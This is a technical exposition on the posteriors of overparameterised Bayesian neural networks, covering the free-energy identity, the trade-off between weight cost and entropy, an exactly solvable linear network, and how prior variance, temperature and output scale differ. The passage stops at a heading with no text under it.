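# Entropy, data fit and prior strength in the posterior of overparameterised neural networks

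## Data fit, weight cost and entropy in the posterior

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. The prior is the distribution chosen before seeing any data, and conditioning it on the training examples gives the posterior. Predictions average the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior. A large network can usually fit the same data in a vast number of ways. The posterior probability of each way depends on how well it fits, how large its weights are, and how much of weight space it occupies.

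### The network and its posterior

The simplest case has one hidden layer and a single output:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{N^{\gamma}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each of the $N$ hidden neurons, where $N$ is the width, takes a weighted sum $w_i\cdot x$ of the $d$ input coordinates, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, multiplies the result by a last-layer weight $a_i$, and adds it to the output. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the sum over neurons is scaled down as the width grows. Standard scaling has $\gamma=1/2$ and mean-field scaling has $\gamma=1$. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies this network with an independent Gaussian prior on every weight, with variance $\sigma_a^2$ for each $a_i$ and $\sigma_w^2/d$ for each entry of $w_i$. A strong prior has small variance. It acts like weight decay in ordinary training, which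 adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss.

To keep the formulas short, let $w$ now stand for all $D$ weights together, with one prior variance $\sigma^2$ and prior density $p_0(w)$. (If the variance differs between layers, each squared weight below goes over twice its own variance.) Suppose that each of $P$ training labels $y_\mu$ equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\kappa$. The negative log-likelihood is then, up to a constant,

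$$E(w)=\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\bigl(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\bigr)^2,$$

which is the data-fit energy. A small $\kappa$ makes errors expensive. Changing $\kappa$ and changing $\sigma^2$ have different effects, although both alter the balance between data and prior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$p(w)=\frac{p_0(w)\,e^{-E(w)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int p_0(w)\,e^{-E(w)}\,dw.$$

The normalising constant $Z$ is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the probability of the observed labels when the network's weights are drawn at random from the prior.

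The neurons are independent under the prior, but the data couple them. Göring and colleagues show how by expanding the square in the energy. One term grows with a neuron's own activity, another falls when a neuron's activation matches the labels, and a third depends on how much the activations of each pair of neurons overlap. Because of the pair term, the best weights for one neuron depend on the weights of all the others, and the posterior does not factor into a product over neurons.

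A network is overparameterised when it has more hidden neurons than the task needs. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a linear network with one input and $M$ hidden neurons. It computes $f(x)=\beta x$ with $\beta=\sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$, so it uses $2M$ weights to represent one slope. Swapping two neurons doesn't change the function. Doubling one of a neuron's two weights and halving the other doesn't either, but it changes the squared norm of the weights and hence the prior density. Two settings of the weights can therefore give the same predictions but have different posterior probability.

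### The free-energy identity

Take any distribution $q$ over the weights, and define its free energy as

$$F[q]=\langle E\rangle_q+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p_0(w)}\,dw.$$

The first term is the average energy of networks drawn from $q$. The second is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, from $q$ to the prior, measured in nats (natural-log units). It penalises moving away from the prior. If the prior gives $M$ candidates equal probability, the penalty for choosing one of them is $\log M$. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes the relative entropy as the general replacement for $\log M$ when the candidates form a continuum.

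The posterior is the distribution with the lowest free energy. To see this, compare $q$ with the posterior $p$. Since $\log p=\log p_0-E-\log Z$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q\,\bigl(\log q-\log p_0+E+\log Z\bigr)\,dw=F[q]+\log Z,$$

and so

$$F[q]=-\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the minimum of $F$ is $-\log Z$, reached only at $q=p$. This result is exact, and its derivation uses no property of neural networks. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, trace it to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback. The general version is usually named after Donsker and Varadhan (1976), and Arnold Zellner rediscovered it for statistics in 1988.

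The identity also implies that the value of $F$ for any trial distribution $q$ is an upper bound on $-\log Z$, too high by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Variational inference uses this by minimising $F$ over a convenient family of distributions. Singular learning theory has a large-sample formula for $-\log Z$, the minimum of $F$ over all distributions. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) puts that theory in thermodynamic language.

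### Splitting the price into weight cost and entropy

For a Gaussian prior the relative entropy comes apart into two familiar pieces. Substituting $\log p_0(w)=-\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2-\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$ gives

$$F[q]=\underbrace{\langle E\rangle_q}_{\text{data fit}}+\underbrace{\frac{\langle\|w\|^2\rangle_q}{2\sigma^2}}_{\text{weight cost}}-\underbrace{H[q]}_{\text{entropy}}+\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

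where $H[q]=-\int q\log q\,dw$ is the differential entropy, a measure of how much weight space $q$ occupies. The last term is a constant as long as the prior stays fixed. It has to stay in the formula when the comparison is between two prior variances.

The entropy is easy to underrate. The prior density is highest at $w=0$, where the weight cost is zero, but a draw from the prior almost never lands near that point because there is far more space at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the origin than close to it. The average weight cost of a draw is $D/2$, which is 500 for a network with a thousand weights. For the prior itself, the weight cost, the entropy and the constant cancel, so the relative entropy is zero.

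The weight cost and the entropy can change separately, even for a single weight. If fitting the data confines the weight to a Gaussian around zero with a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the weight cost drops from 0.5 to 0.005 and the entropy drops by $\log 10\approx 2.30$, so the relative entropy is about 1.81 nats. If the fit instead shifts the weight by two prior standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged, the entropy stays the same and the weight cost rises by 2, so the relative entropy is 2 nats, about as much as for confining the weight near zero.

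A weight adds nothing to the relative entropy if its posterior matches its prior and is independent of the other weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how heavily the prior penalises a solution. Even in a network with a million weights, only the directions in which the data move or narrow the distribution add to the penalty.

The relative sizes of the loss, weight cost and entropy depend on how the output is scaled. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that all three are of the same order when the scaling exponent $\gamma$ is 1. In their variational problem, entropy is the minor term when $\gamma>1$, and weight cost is the minor term when $\gamma<1$.

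### Counting weights by their error

A second way to write the evidence makes the role of sheer numbers plainer. Sort the weights by energy, and let $g(E)\,dE$ be the prior probability that a random draw has energy between $E$ and $E+dE$. Then

$$Z=\int g(E)\,e^{-E}\,dE.$$

Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, starts from this formula to compute the evidence. The formula was in use in statistics more than a decade earlier. *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis* (2013) credits it to a 2012 paper by Michael Habeck, and *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) draws the same parallel with statistical physics, where $g$ is the density of states. The formula reduces an integral over $D$ dimensions to an integral over one, but the difficulty shifts to finding $g$, which can be extremely small at the low energies that matter.

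As the energy falls, $e^{-E}$ grows and $g(E)$ usually shrinks. Their product peaks where $d\log g/dE=1$, the point at which log prior mass falls by one nat per unit decrease in energy. Most of the posterior lies around that energy, which can be well above the lowest one the network can reach.

Binary weight settings can be counted directly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats a network with $n$ binary weights as one of $2^n$ possibilities and sorts them by training and test accuracy. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) looks at networks learning XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many weight settings have zero loss when the network has two or more hidden neurons, but none do when it has only one.

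Prior mass connects the counting form to the free energy. Let $S$ be a set of weight settings, such as all those that solve a task in a certain way, and let $p_0(S)$ be the probability that a draw from the prior falls in it. Let $q$ be the prior restricted to $S$ and renormalised. Its relative entropy to the prior is exactly $-\log p_0(S)$. Vaintrob and Hänni base their measure of a target function's complexity on this fact. The free energy $F$ of the set is its average energy minus the logarithm of its prior mass. If every member of $S$ has the same energy, $e^{-F}$ is exactly $S$'s contribution to the evidence, and two such sets $A$ and $B$ have posterior probabilities in the ratio $e^{-F_A}:e^{-F_B}$. If the energy varies within the set, $e^{-F}$ slightly understates the contribution.

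### A worse fit that wins

Suppose a network has two families of solutions. Family A fits the data closely, with energy 2, but has a prior mass of only $e^{-40}$. Family B fits worse, with energy 10, but has a larger prior mass of $e^{-25}$.

| | Energy | −log prior mass | Free energy | Energy, four times the data | Free energy, four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2 | 40 | 42 | 8 | 48 |
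| Family B | 10 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 65 |

On the original data, B has the lower free energy, and its posterior probability is $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, times that of A. Any network in A has a likelihood about 3,000 times that of any network in B, but B is still more probable because a random draw from the prior falls in B about three million times as often as in A.

Energy is a sum over training examples, and prior mass does not depend on the data. If the error per example stays the same, quadrupling the data therefore quadruples both energies and leaves both prior masses unchanged. Family A then has $e^{17}$ times the posterior mass of the other family. The two families have equal posterior mass at 1.875 times the original amount of data.

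Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, have a general bound of this kind, and it follows from the free-energy identity in two steps. Let $k$ be the average squared error per training example of a network drawn from the prior. Using the prior itself as the trial distribution gives $-\log Z\le Pk/2\kappa$. And because $e^{-E}$ never exceeds one, the posterior probability of a set $S$ is at most $p_0(S)/Z$. Together,

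$$\log p(S)\le\log p_0(S)+\frac{Pk}{2\kappa}.$$

For $S$ to hold a sizeable share of the posterior, the number of examples $P$ must reach roughly $-2\kappa\log p_0(S)/k$. With $\kappa=k$ and a prior mass of $p_0(S)=e^{-40}$, that is 80 examples. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it no longer constrains $P$ as $\kappa$ goes to zero, because the bound also goes to zero.

A low free energy also does not guarantee good predictions on new data. Yallup computed the evidence for small classifiers with two hidden layers of 16 neurons on five public datasets, comparing two nonlinear functions, tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve) and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). On red-wine quality ratings, the log evidence was 37 nats higher for ReLU, but tanh did slightly better on held-out examples, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.909 against 0.930. The rankings by evidence and by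 held-out performance also differed on two of the other datasets.

### Several meanings of "energy" and "entropy"

Plummer and Yallup use "energy" for the negative log-likelihood alone. Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, treats the whole training objective as the energy, which for a network with weight decay includes the weight cost. Both choices are legitimate because, as Singh and colleagues note, the posterior is the same whether a penalty on the weights sits in the prior or in the loss. Rubin and colleagues use "energy" for a bound on minus the log prior probability that a random network aligns with the target, which includes no training error. Vaintrob and Hänni take minus the log prior probability of fitting a target to a given accuracy, divide by the width, and call the result "reduced entropy", although it is nearly the same quantity as Rubin and colleagues'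 energy.

"Entropy" has at least three meanings. It can be the differential entropy $H$, as in Okanohara's free energy, minus the relative entropy to the prior, or the logarithm of an amount of weight space. In the third sense, Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, defines it as the log volume of weights with a given training or test error, and Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, count the binary weight settings that produce each loss value. The sign also varies, so a large reduced entropy means that few weight settings fit the data, whereas a large log volume means that many do.

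$H$ and minus the relative entropy can each change while the other stays fixed. In the single-weight example, a shift of two standard deviations left $H$ unchanged and lowered minus the relative entropy by 2. Measuring all the weights in different units changes $H$ but not the relative entropy, so only differences in $H$ are meaningful. For the prior restricted to a set $S$, minus the relative entropy equals the log prior mass, while $H$ equals the log prior mass plus the weight cost plus a constant.

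From here on, "energy" means the data-fit energy and excludes the weight cost. "Entropy" without a qualifier means the differential entropy. When the volume of weight space is measured under the prior, the entropic term is the log prior mass, which already includes the weight cost. "Free energy" means expected energy plus relative entropy to the prior.

### Langevin sampling

One training procedure has this posterior as its long-run distribution. Langevin sampling is gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. At each step of size $\eta$ the weights change by

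$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\Bigl[\nabla\,\tfrac12\sum_{\mu}\bigl(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\bigr)^2+\lambda w\Bigr]+\sqrt{2\eta\kappa}\;\xi,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\xi$ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. The gradient pulls towards a better fit, the decay pulls towards zero, and the noise keeps the weights wandering over whatever region the two pulls leave open. For small steps and long runs, the distribution of $w$ settles to one proportional to $\exp(-E(w)-\lambda\|w\|^2/2\kappa)$. That is the posterior, with noise variance $\kappa$ and prior variance $\kappa/\lambda$. (Göring and colleagues average the squared error over examples where this formula sums half of it, so their noise strength needs converting before a comparison.) In the limit of small steps the approach is downhill throughout: Okanohara shows that the expected objective minus temperature times entropy never increases along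 the way, and dividing that quantity by the temperature, here $\kappa$, gives the three-term free energy up to a constant.

However, the settling can take very long. Yallup built an artificial posterior with a broad region and a narrow one that held 90% of the probability. A population of samplers that used Langevin moves and phased the data in gradually underestimated the log evidence by 2.3 nats. That is $\log 10$, the shortfall expected if the samplers never found the narrow region. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent departs further from posterior sampling, because its noise comes from the random choice of training batches and is often heavy-tailed, as Okanohara notes. Rubin and colleagues treat the posterior as an exact description of Langevin training and as a proxy for ordinary training.

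## A linear network in which the balance can be computed exactly

If the neurons are linear and the only input is $x=1$, the network of the previous section reduces to

$$f=\frac{1}{N^{\gamma}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_iw_i.$$

The network can only output one number, but its weight cost, entropy and energy have short formulas, so a few lines of algebra give the whole balance. The prior standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_w$ matter only through their product, $s=\sigma_a\sigma_w$.

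Under the prior, each product $a_iw_i$ has mean zero and standard deviation $s$. For the network to output $u$, the $N$ products must average $uN^{\gamma-1}$. Measured in units of $s$, that average is

$$v=\frac{uN^{\gamma-1}}{s}.$$

In a network drawn from the prior, $v$ is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ in size, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. Any fixed nonzero value of $v$ therefore becomes less probable as the width grows.

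### The prior cost of an output

By Cramér's theorem, the probability that $N$ independent draws have an untypical average $v$ falls roughly like $e^{-NI(v)}$, where $I(v)$ is the decay rate per draw. Prochno (2024), in *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis*, contrasts this with the central limit theorem. Typical fluctuations of an average follow the same bell curve for almost any distribution of the draws, whereas $I$ usually depends on that distribution.

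An unusual average can arise in many ways, such as a few neurons having enormous weights or all of them shifting a little. When $N$ is large, nearly all the probability comes from the least improbable way, in which every neuron follows the same altered distribution. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, proves the theorem in this form: $I(v)$ is the smallest relative entropy to the prior of any one-neuron distribution with the required average. The distribution that attains this minimum, called the tilted prior, is the prior multiplied by an exponential factor that favours the required products. Yu also covers the distribution of a single neuron given the average, which converges to the tilted prior as $N$ grows. The tilted prior therefore also describes the weights of networks that produce the output.

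For this network the tilt is easy to carry out. Write $A=a/\sigma_a$ and $W=w/\sigma_w$, which are standard Gaussians under the prior. The tilted density is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12A^2-\tfrac12W^2+tAW\Bigr),\qquad -1<t<1.$$

This is again a Gaussian with mean zero. Both variables now have variance $1/(1-t^2)$, their correlation is $t$, and the average of $AW$ is $t/(1-t^2)$. Setting that average equal to $v$ gives a quadratic equation for $t$, with the solution

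$$t=\frac{r-1}{2v},\qquad r=\sqrt{1+4v^2},\qquad \frac{1}{1-t^2}=\frac{r+1}{2}.$$

The weight cost of a neuron is the average of $(A^2+W^2)/2$. It is 1 under the prior and $(r+1)/2$ after tilting, so the extra weight cost is $(r-1)/2$. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. That determinant rises from 1 to $1/(1-t^2)$, so the entropy rises by $\tfrac12\log\frac{r+1}{2}$. The net cost is the difference:

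$$I(v)=\frac{r-1}{2}-\frac12\log\frac{r+1}{2}.$$

The table gives the three quantities in nats per neuron, with two simpler expressions for comparison.

| $v$ | Extra weight cost | Entropy gain | Net cost $I(v)$ | $v^2/2$ | $\lvert v\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.51 | 1.18 | 8.34 | 50 | 10 |

The whole network's cost is $N$ times as large. With 100 neurons and $v=1$ it comes to about 38 nats.

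Cramér's theorem applies to large $N$, but the exact prior is also known here. *A note on the distribution of the product* (Gaunt, 2018) gives the density of the average of $N$ Gaussian products in terms of a Bessel function. By this formula, an average of $v=1$ is less probable than an average of zero by 0.450 nats per neuron at width 10 and by 0.384 at width 100. Cramér's theorem gives 0.377, so the approximation is rough at width 10 and good at width 100.

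### Why the entropy rises

The entropy increases here because the weights have to grow to produce the particular output, and larger weights spread over more space. In the single-weight example of the previous section, the data lowered the entropy by confining a weight near zero.

Each of a neuron's two weights has its variance multiplied by $(r+1)/2$, which on its own would raise the entropy by $\log\frac{r+1}{2}$. But the two weights also become correlated, since they must tend to have the same sign if $u$ is positive, and this correlation removes exactly half of that increase. The tilt stretches the circular prior distribution of the weights along the line $A=W$ and squeezes it along $A=-W$. At $v=1$, the variances along these two lines are 2.62 and 0.62 times the prior's.

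The relative entropy is positive in spite of this, because the weight cost always rises by more than the entropy.

### From a ridge penalty to a minimum-norm cost

When $v$ is small, the extra weight penalty is close to $v^2$ and the entropy gain is close to $v^2/2$. The net penalty is therefore about $v^2/2$, which is a ridge penalty (one proportional to the square of the output). Entropy cancels half the weight penalty, so considering only the size of the weights would overestimate the prior's penalty on the output by a factor of two. The central limit theorem is still accurate in this region, and the quadratic comes from the logarithm of its bell curve.

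When $|v|$ is large, the extra weight penalty is about $|v|-\tfrac12$, while the entropy gain is only about $\tfrac12\log|v|$. The ratio of the net penalty to $|v|$ therefore approaches 1 slowly, from 0.83 at $v=10$ to 0.97 at $v=100$.

The limit $|v|$ is the smallest weight penalty with which a network can produce the output. Since $(A^2+W^2)/2\ge|AW|$, with equality when $|A|=|W|$, a neuron whose two weights have product $v$ has a weight penalty of at least $|v|$. Kobialka and colleagues apply this inequality to the same one-input network. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for a model with many coefficients, each the product of its own two weights, and shows that penalising the squared weights is exactly equivalent to penalising the absolute values of the coefficients, as in the LASSO.

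Entropy therefore offsets only a small part of the extra weight penalty when $v$ is large, 12% at $v=10$ and 2% at $v=100$. It still determines how the output is divided among the neurons, because the minimum weight penalty is the same whether one neuron produces the whole output or all of them contribute equally. With 100 neurons and $v=10$, the relative entropy would be about 996 nats if a single neuron produced the whole output, compared with 834 when all 100 follow the tilted distribution. Sharing the output gives a lower relative entropy at every $v$ because the slope of $I$ is $t$, which rises with $v$ but never reaches 1.

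### The same cost from a changing kernel

*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) derives an equivalent formula in a different way, which shows what happens in the hidden layer. It uses the kernel, a function that measures how similar the hidden activations are for two inputs. With one input, the kernel is a single number, the average squared activation. Let $k$ be this number divided by its typical value under the prior. Changing the kernel from 1 to $k$ lowers the log-probability under the prior by $\tfrac12(k-1-\log k)$ per neuron. Once the hidden weights are fixed, the output is Gaussian with variance proportional to $k$, so an output of $v$ lowers the log-probability by a further $v^2/(2k)$ per neuron. The sum of these two terms is smallest at $k=(r+1)/2$, where it equals $I(v)$.

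At $v=1$ the best kernel is 1.62 times its prior value. This change adds a penalty of 0.07 nats per neuron but reduces the output's penalty from 0.50 to 0.31. At $v=10$ the kernel grows by a factor of 10.5, and the total penalty is 8.34, compared with 50 if the kernel were held at its prior value. The hidden weights change because this makes the required output more probable. Since the labels determine the required output, this is already feature learning in the broad sense, although there is only one feature to learn.

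### Adding a training example

Suppose now that the training set is the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, with mean-field scaling ($\gamma=1$) and noise variance $\kappa=0.1/N$. The energy is $(u-1)^2/2\kappa=5N(u-1)^2$. Dividing the free energy by $N$ leaves

$$5(u-1)^2+I(u/s).$$

As the width grows, the posterior concentrates on the output that minimises this expression, which satisfies $10(1-u)=t/s$. The solution is $u\approx0.94$ for $s=1$ and $u\approx0.21$ for $s=0.1$, a much stronger prior. At width 100 the posterior standard deviation of the output is about 0.03 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so nearly every network in the posterior has an output close to the corresponding solution.

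With the strong prior, fitting the label exactly would require $v=10$, which has a prior penalty of 8.34 nats per neuron. Outputting zero has no prior penalty but an energy of 5 per neuron. The posterior settles between these at $v\approx2.1$, with an energy of 3.12 and a prior penalty of 1.17, for a total of 4.29.

Replacing $I$ in the calculation with its quadratic limit, $v^2/2$, corresponds to using a fixed kernel. Replacing it with its other limit, $|v|$, leaves out entropy, and the solution is then the output of the single most probable setting of the weights.

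| | Posterior output | Kernel fixed at its prior value | Weight cost without entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| $s=0.1$ | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |

The three answers nearly agree for the weak prior but differ greatly for the strong one. There, a fixed kernel gives less than half the posterior's output, and the most probable weight setting has every weight at zero. This happens because $|v|$ has a corner at the origin. Moving away from zero increases the weight penalty at a rate of $1/s$ per neuron, while the energy falls at a rate of at most 10. The two rates are equal at $s=0.1$, and any smaller $s$ also gives exactly zero. The posterior has no such threshold, because $I$ is flat at the origin and a small output barely increases it. Even at $s=0.05$, the posterior produces an output of about 0.03. So for some priors, the peak of the posterior density is a network that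 has learned nothing, while typical networks drawn from the same posterior have learned part of the label.

If $\kappa$ were fixed instead of set to $0.1/N$, the prior cost would grow in proportion to $N$ while the energy of one example stayed the same, and the output would shrink to zero. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) similarly shows that, for the kernels of networks with many channels, the rate function is the same under the posterior as under the prior if the likelihood stays fixed while the width grows. The data then do not alter the cost of an unusual kernel. Papagiannouli and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the loss by the width, as the example here does. More data would also work, since ten labels per neuron, all for the same input and averaging 1, have the same effect at $\kappa=1$ as the single label has at $\kappa=0.1/N$.

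### Width and prior variance

The penalty per neuron depends on the width and the prior only through $v=uN^{\gamma-1}/s$. For a fixed nonzero output and a fixed prior, the effect of widening the network therefore depends on $\gamma$.

- If $\gamma<1$, $v$ goes to zero. The cost becomes quadratic, the kernel returns to its prior value, and each neuron's share of the output disappears into its prior fluctuations.
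- If $\gamma=1$, $v$ stays constant, and weight cost and entropy remain comparable at any width.
- If $\gamma>1$, $v$ goes to infinity, and the cost approaches the minimum-norm cost.

A network of 100 neurons with $u=s=1$ reproduces the rows of the cost table. Its $v$ is 0.1 under standard scaling, 1 under mean-field scaling and 10 for $\gamma=3/2$. At width 10,000, these values are 0.01, 1 and 100. Vaintrob and Hänni describe the corresponding regimes for nonlinear networks.

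Reducing the prior variance moves $v$ in the same direction as raising $\gamma$. If $s$ is proportional to $N^{-1/2}$, a network with standard scaling has the same $v$ at every width, like a mean-field network with a fixed prior. It makes no difference which layer has the strong prior. Making $\sigma_a$ four times larger and $\sigma_w$ four times smaller changes the sizes of the individual weights but not the distribution of the output.

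The total prior penalty is $NI(v)$, however, so it differs between two networks with the same $v$ but different widths. Whether they make the same predictions also depends on the noise variance. Under standard scaling the total penalty is close to $u^2/2s^2$, which has no factor of $N$, so the effect of a single example with a fixed $\kappa$ can be comparable to that of the prior at any width.

### What one linear input cannot show

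The calculation is short because the product of two Gaussian weights is quadratic, so tilting the Gaussian gives another Gaussian. With a nonlinear neuron, the calculation is no longer this simple. For ReLU, *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024) expresses the rate function as a power series. Papagiannouli and colleagues compute it numerically for one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons. They also drew ten million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256 and measured how often the output exceeded various thresholds. The measured rates approached the predicted rates as the width increased. This is reasonable evidence that the large-width rate function is informative at ordinary widths, at least for a network with one input coordinate and one output.

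Depth weakens the prior's penalty on large outputs, even when the neurons are linear. Papagiannouli and colleagues find that with $L$ hidden layers, the penalty on a large output $u$ grows like $|u|^{2/(L+1)}$. This is proportional to $|u|$ for one hidden layer, as above, and to $|u|^{2/3}$ for two.

With many inputs, the kernel becomes a matrix, and the data can change its shape as well as its size. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) still gives exact formulas for the predictions and the evidence with zero label noise, for any training set, width and depth. These formulas use special functions that are much harder to interpret than $I(v)$.

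The example also has no competition between features, because there is only one linear input and every neuron computes a multiple of it. In a real network, neurons are not assigned to features in advance, and a neuron that aligns with one feature is less available for the others. If each feature instead had its own group of neurons, the penalties would add. The ridge-like penalty would then shrink every coefficient in proportion, while the minimum-norm penalty would subtract a fixed amount from each, removing the weak ones first. Both terms of the free energy are also convex in $u$, so there is only one minimum and it moves smoothly as the prior changes. A sudden switch from one kind of solution to another would require a richer network.

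## How prior variance, temperature and output scale differ

In the linear network, the learned output depended on the prior variance and the noise variance $\kappa$. Papers on Bayesian networks often also adjust a temperature $T$, but the term refers to two different operations, one of which also changes the prior.

### Three controls

Up to a constant, the log posterior density is $-E(w)-\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Changing the prior variance $\sigma^2$ rescales only the weight penalty $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Tempering the likelihood, which means raising it to the power $1/T$, rescales only the energy $E(w)$. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, point out that with Gaussian label noise, tempering is the same as changing the noise variance from $\kappa$ to $T\kappa$.

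Raising the whole posterior to the power $1/T$ rescales the prior as well as the likelihood. It changes $\kappa$ to $T\kappa$ and $\sigma^2$ to $T\sigma^2$, so a low temperature gives the data more weight and also makes the prior stronger. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) calls posteriors "tempered" if only the likelihood is rescaled and "cold" if the prior is rescaled as well. With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior with prior variance $\sigma^2$ is identical to a tempered one with prior variance $T\sigma^2$. A search over enough prior variances will therefore find the same best model either way, as Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) note in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. With a fixed prior variance, the two kinds of rescaling can have opposite effects.

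The table shows this for the linear network with the strong prior of the previous section ($s=0.1$, $\kappa=0.1/N$, a label of 1). $C$ is the average weight cost, $H$ is the entropy, and constants are left out.

| Change | Noise variance | Prior variance | Quantity the posterior minimises | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\kappa$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\langle E\rangle+C-H$ | 0.21 |
| Prior variance times 10 | $\kappa$ | $10\sigma^2$ | $\langle E\rangle+C/10-H$ | 0.94 |
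| Likelihood tempered, $T=0.1$ | $\kappa/10$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\langle E\rangle+(C-H)/10$ | 0.91 |
| Whole posterior tempered, $T=0.1$ | $\kappa/10$ | $\sigma^2/10$ | $\langle E\rangle+C-H/10$ | 0.07 |

Weakening the prior and tempering the likelihood both bring the output close to the label, but cooling the whole posterior moves it further away. Cooling doesn't move the peak of the posterior density, which is at zero weights here, but it reduces the influence of entropy, the only thing keeping the output above zero. Cooling always lowers the average of energy plus weight penalty, but the energy alone can rise, as it does here.

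### What weight decay determines

In Langevin sampling the noise strength $\kappa$ acts as the temperature, so the prior variance $\kappa/\lambda$ is the temperature divided by the weight decay. Raising the noise at a fixed weight decay therefore weakens the prior in the same proportion and so heats the whole posterior. Keeping the prior fixed requires raising the weight decay in proportion to the noise.

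The choice can matter a lot. In the linear example, ten times as much noise at the same weight decay raises the output from 0.21 to 0.55, because the weaker prior raises the output more than the noisier data lowers it. If the weight decay also rises tenfold, the output falls to 0.01.

Gradient descent without noise has no temperature. It moves towards a minimum of half the summed squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|^2/2$, and this minimum is the peak of every posterior with $\kappa/\sigma^2=\lambda$. The weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ therefore fixes the ratio of noise variance to prior variance, but not either variance.

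Averaging the loss over examples changes the conversion. Göring and colleagues use the average squared error and noise of strength $T$, which gives a prior variance of $T$ divided by the weight decay and a noise variance of $\kappa=PT/2$. If $T$ stays fixed, $\kappa$ grows in proportion to the number of examples $P$, so a larger dataset has no more total influence relative to the prior. To keep both $\kappa$ and the prior variance constant as $P$ grows, $T$ and the weight decay must each shrink in proportion to $1/P$.

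### Prior strength is relative to the labels and the noise

Suppose the prior standard deviation of the last-layer weights $a_i$ (the readout) changes from $\sigma_a$ to $c\,\sigma_a$. Write $a_i=c\,b_i$, so that $b_i$ has the original standard deviation, and let $g$ be the network with readout weights $b_i$. Then $f=cg$ and

$$E=\frac{1}{2\kappa}\sum_\mu\bigl(c\,g(x_\mu)-y_\mu\bigr)^2=\frac{1}{2(\kappa/c^2)}\sum_\mu\Bigl(g(x_\mu)-\frac{y_\mu}{c}\Bigr)^2.$$

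The right-hand side is the energy of the original network with labels $y_\mu/c$ and noise variance $\kappa/c^2$, so multiplying the readout's prior standard deviation by $c$ is equivalent to dividing the labels and the noise standard deviation by $c$. The hidden weights have exactly the same posterior in both cases, and the predictions differ only by the factor $c$. This holds at any width and depth and for any nonlinear function, because the argument involves only the last layer.

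Whether $\sigma_a=1$ is a strong or a weak prior therefore depends on the size of the labels and the noise. In the linear example, $s=0.1$ was a strong prior for a label of 1, and the output reached only 21% of the label. If the label is 0.1 and the noise standard deviation is a tenth of what it was, the same prior lets the output reach 94% of the label. In Göring and colleagues' wide-network limit, where the kernel stays at its prior value, the average prediction depends on the noise and the readout prior only through the ratio of their variances, and doubling the labels doubles the average prediction. Outside that limit, changing the size of the labels does more than rescale the average prediction.

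In ReLU networks without biases, rescaling the prior of a hidden layer only rescales the network's outputs, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In tanh networks it also changes the shape of the functions, since larger weights turn a nearly linear response into one closer to a step. Tempering the whole posterior rescales the prior of every layer. In a bias-free ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, this multiplies the outputs of prior draws by $T^{(L+1)/2}$. At $T=0.1$, the factor is 0.1 for one hidden layer and about 0.003 for four.

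### Why a 1/N readout needs a lower temperature

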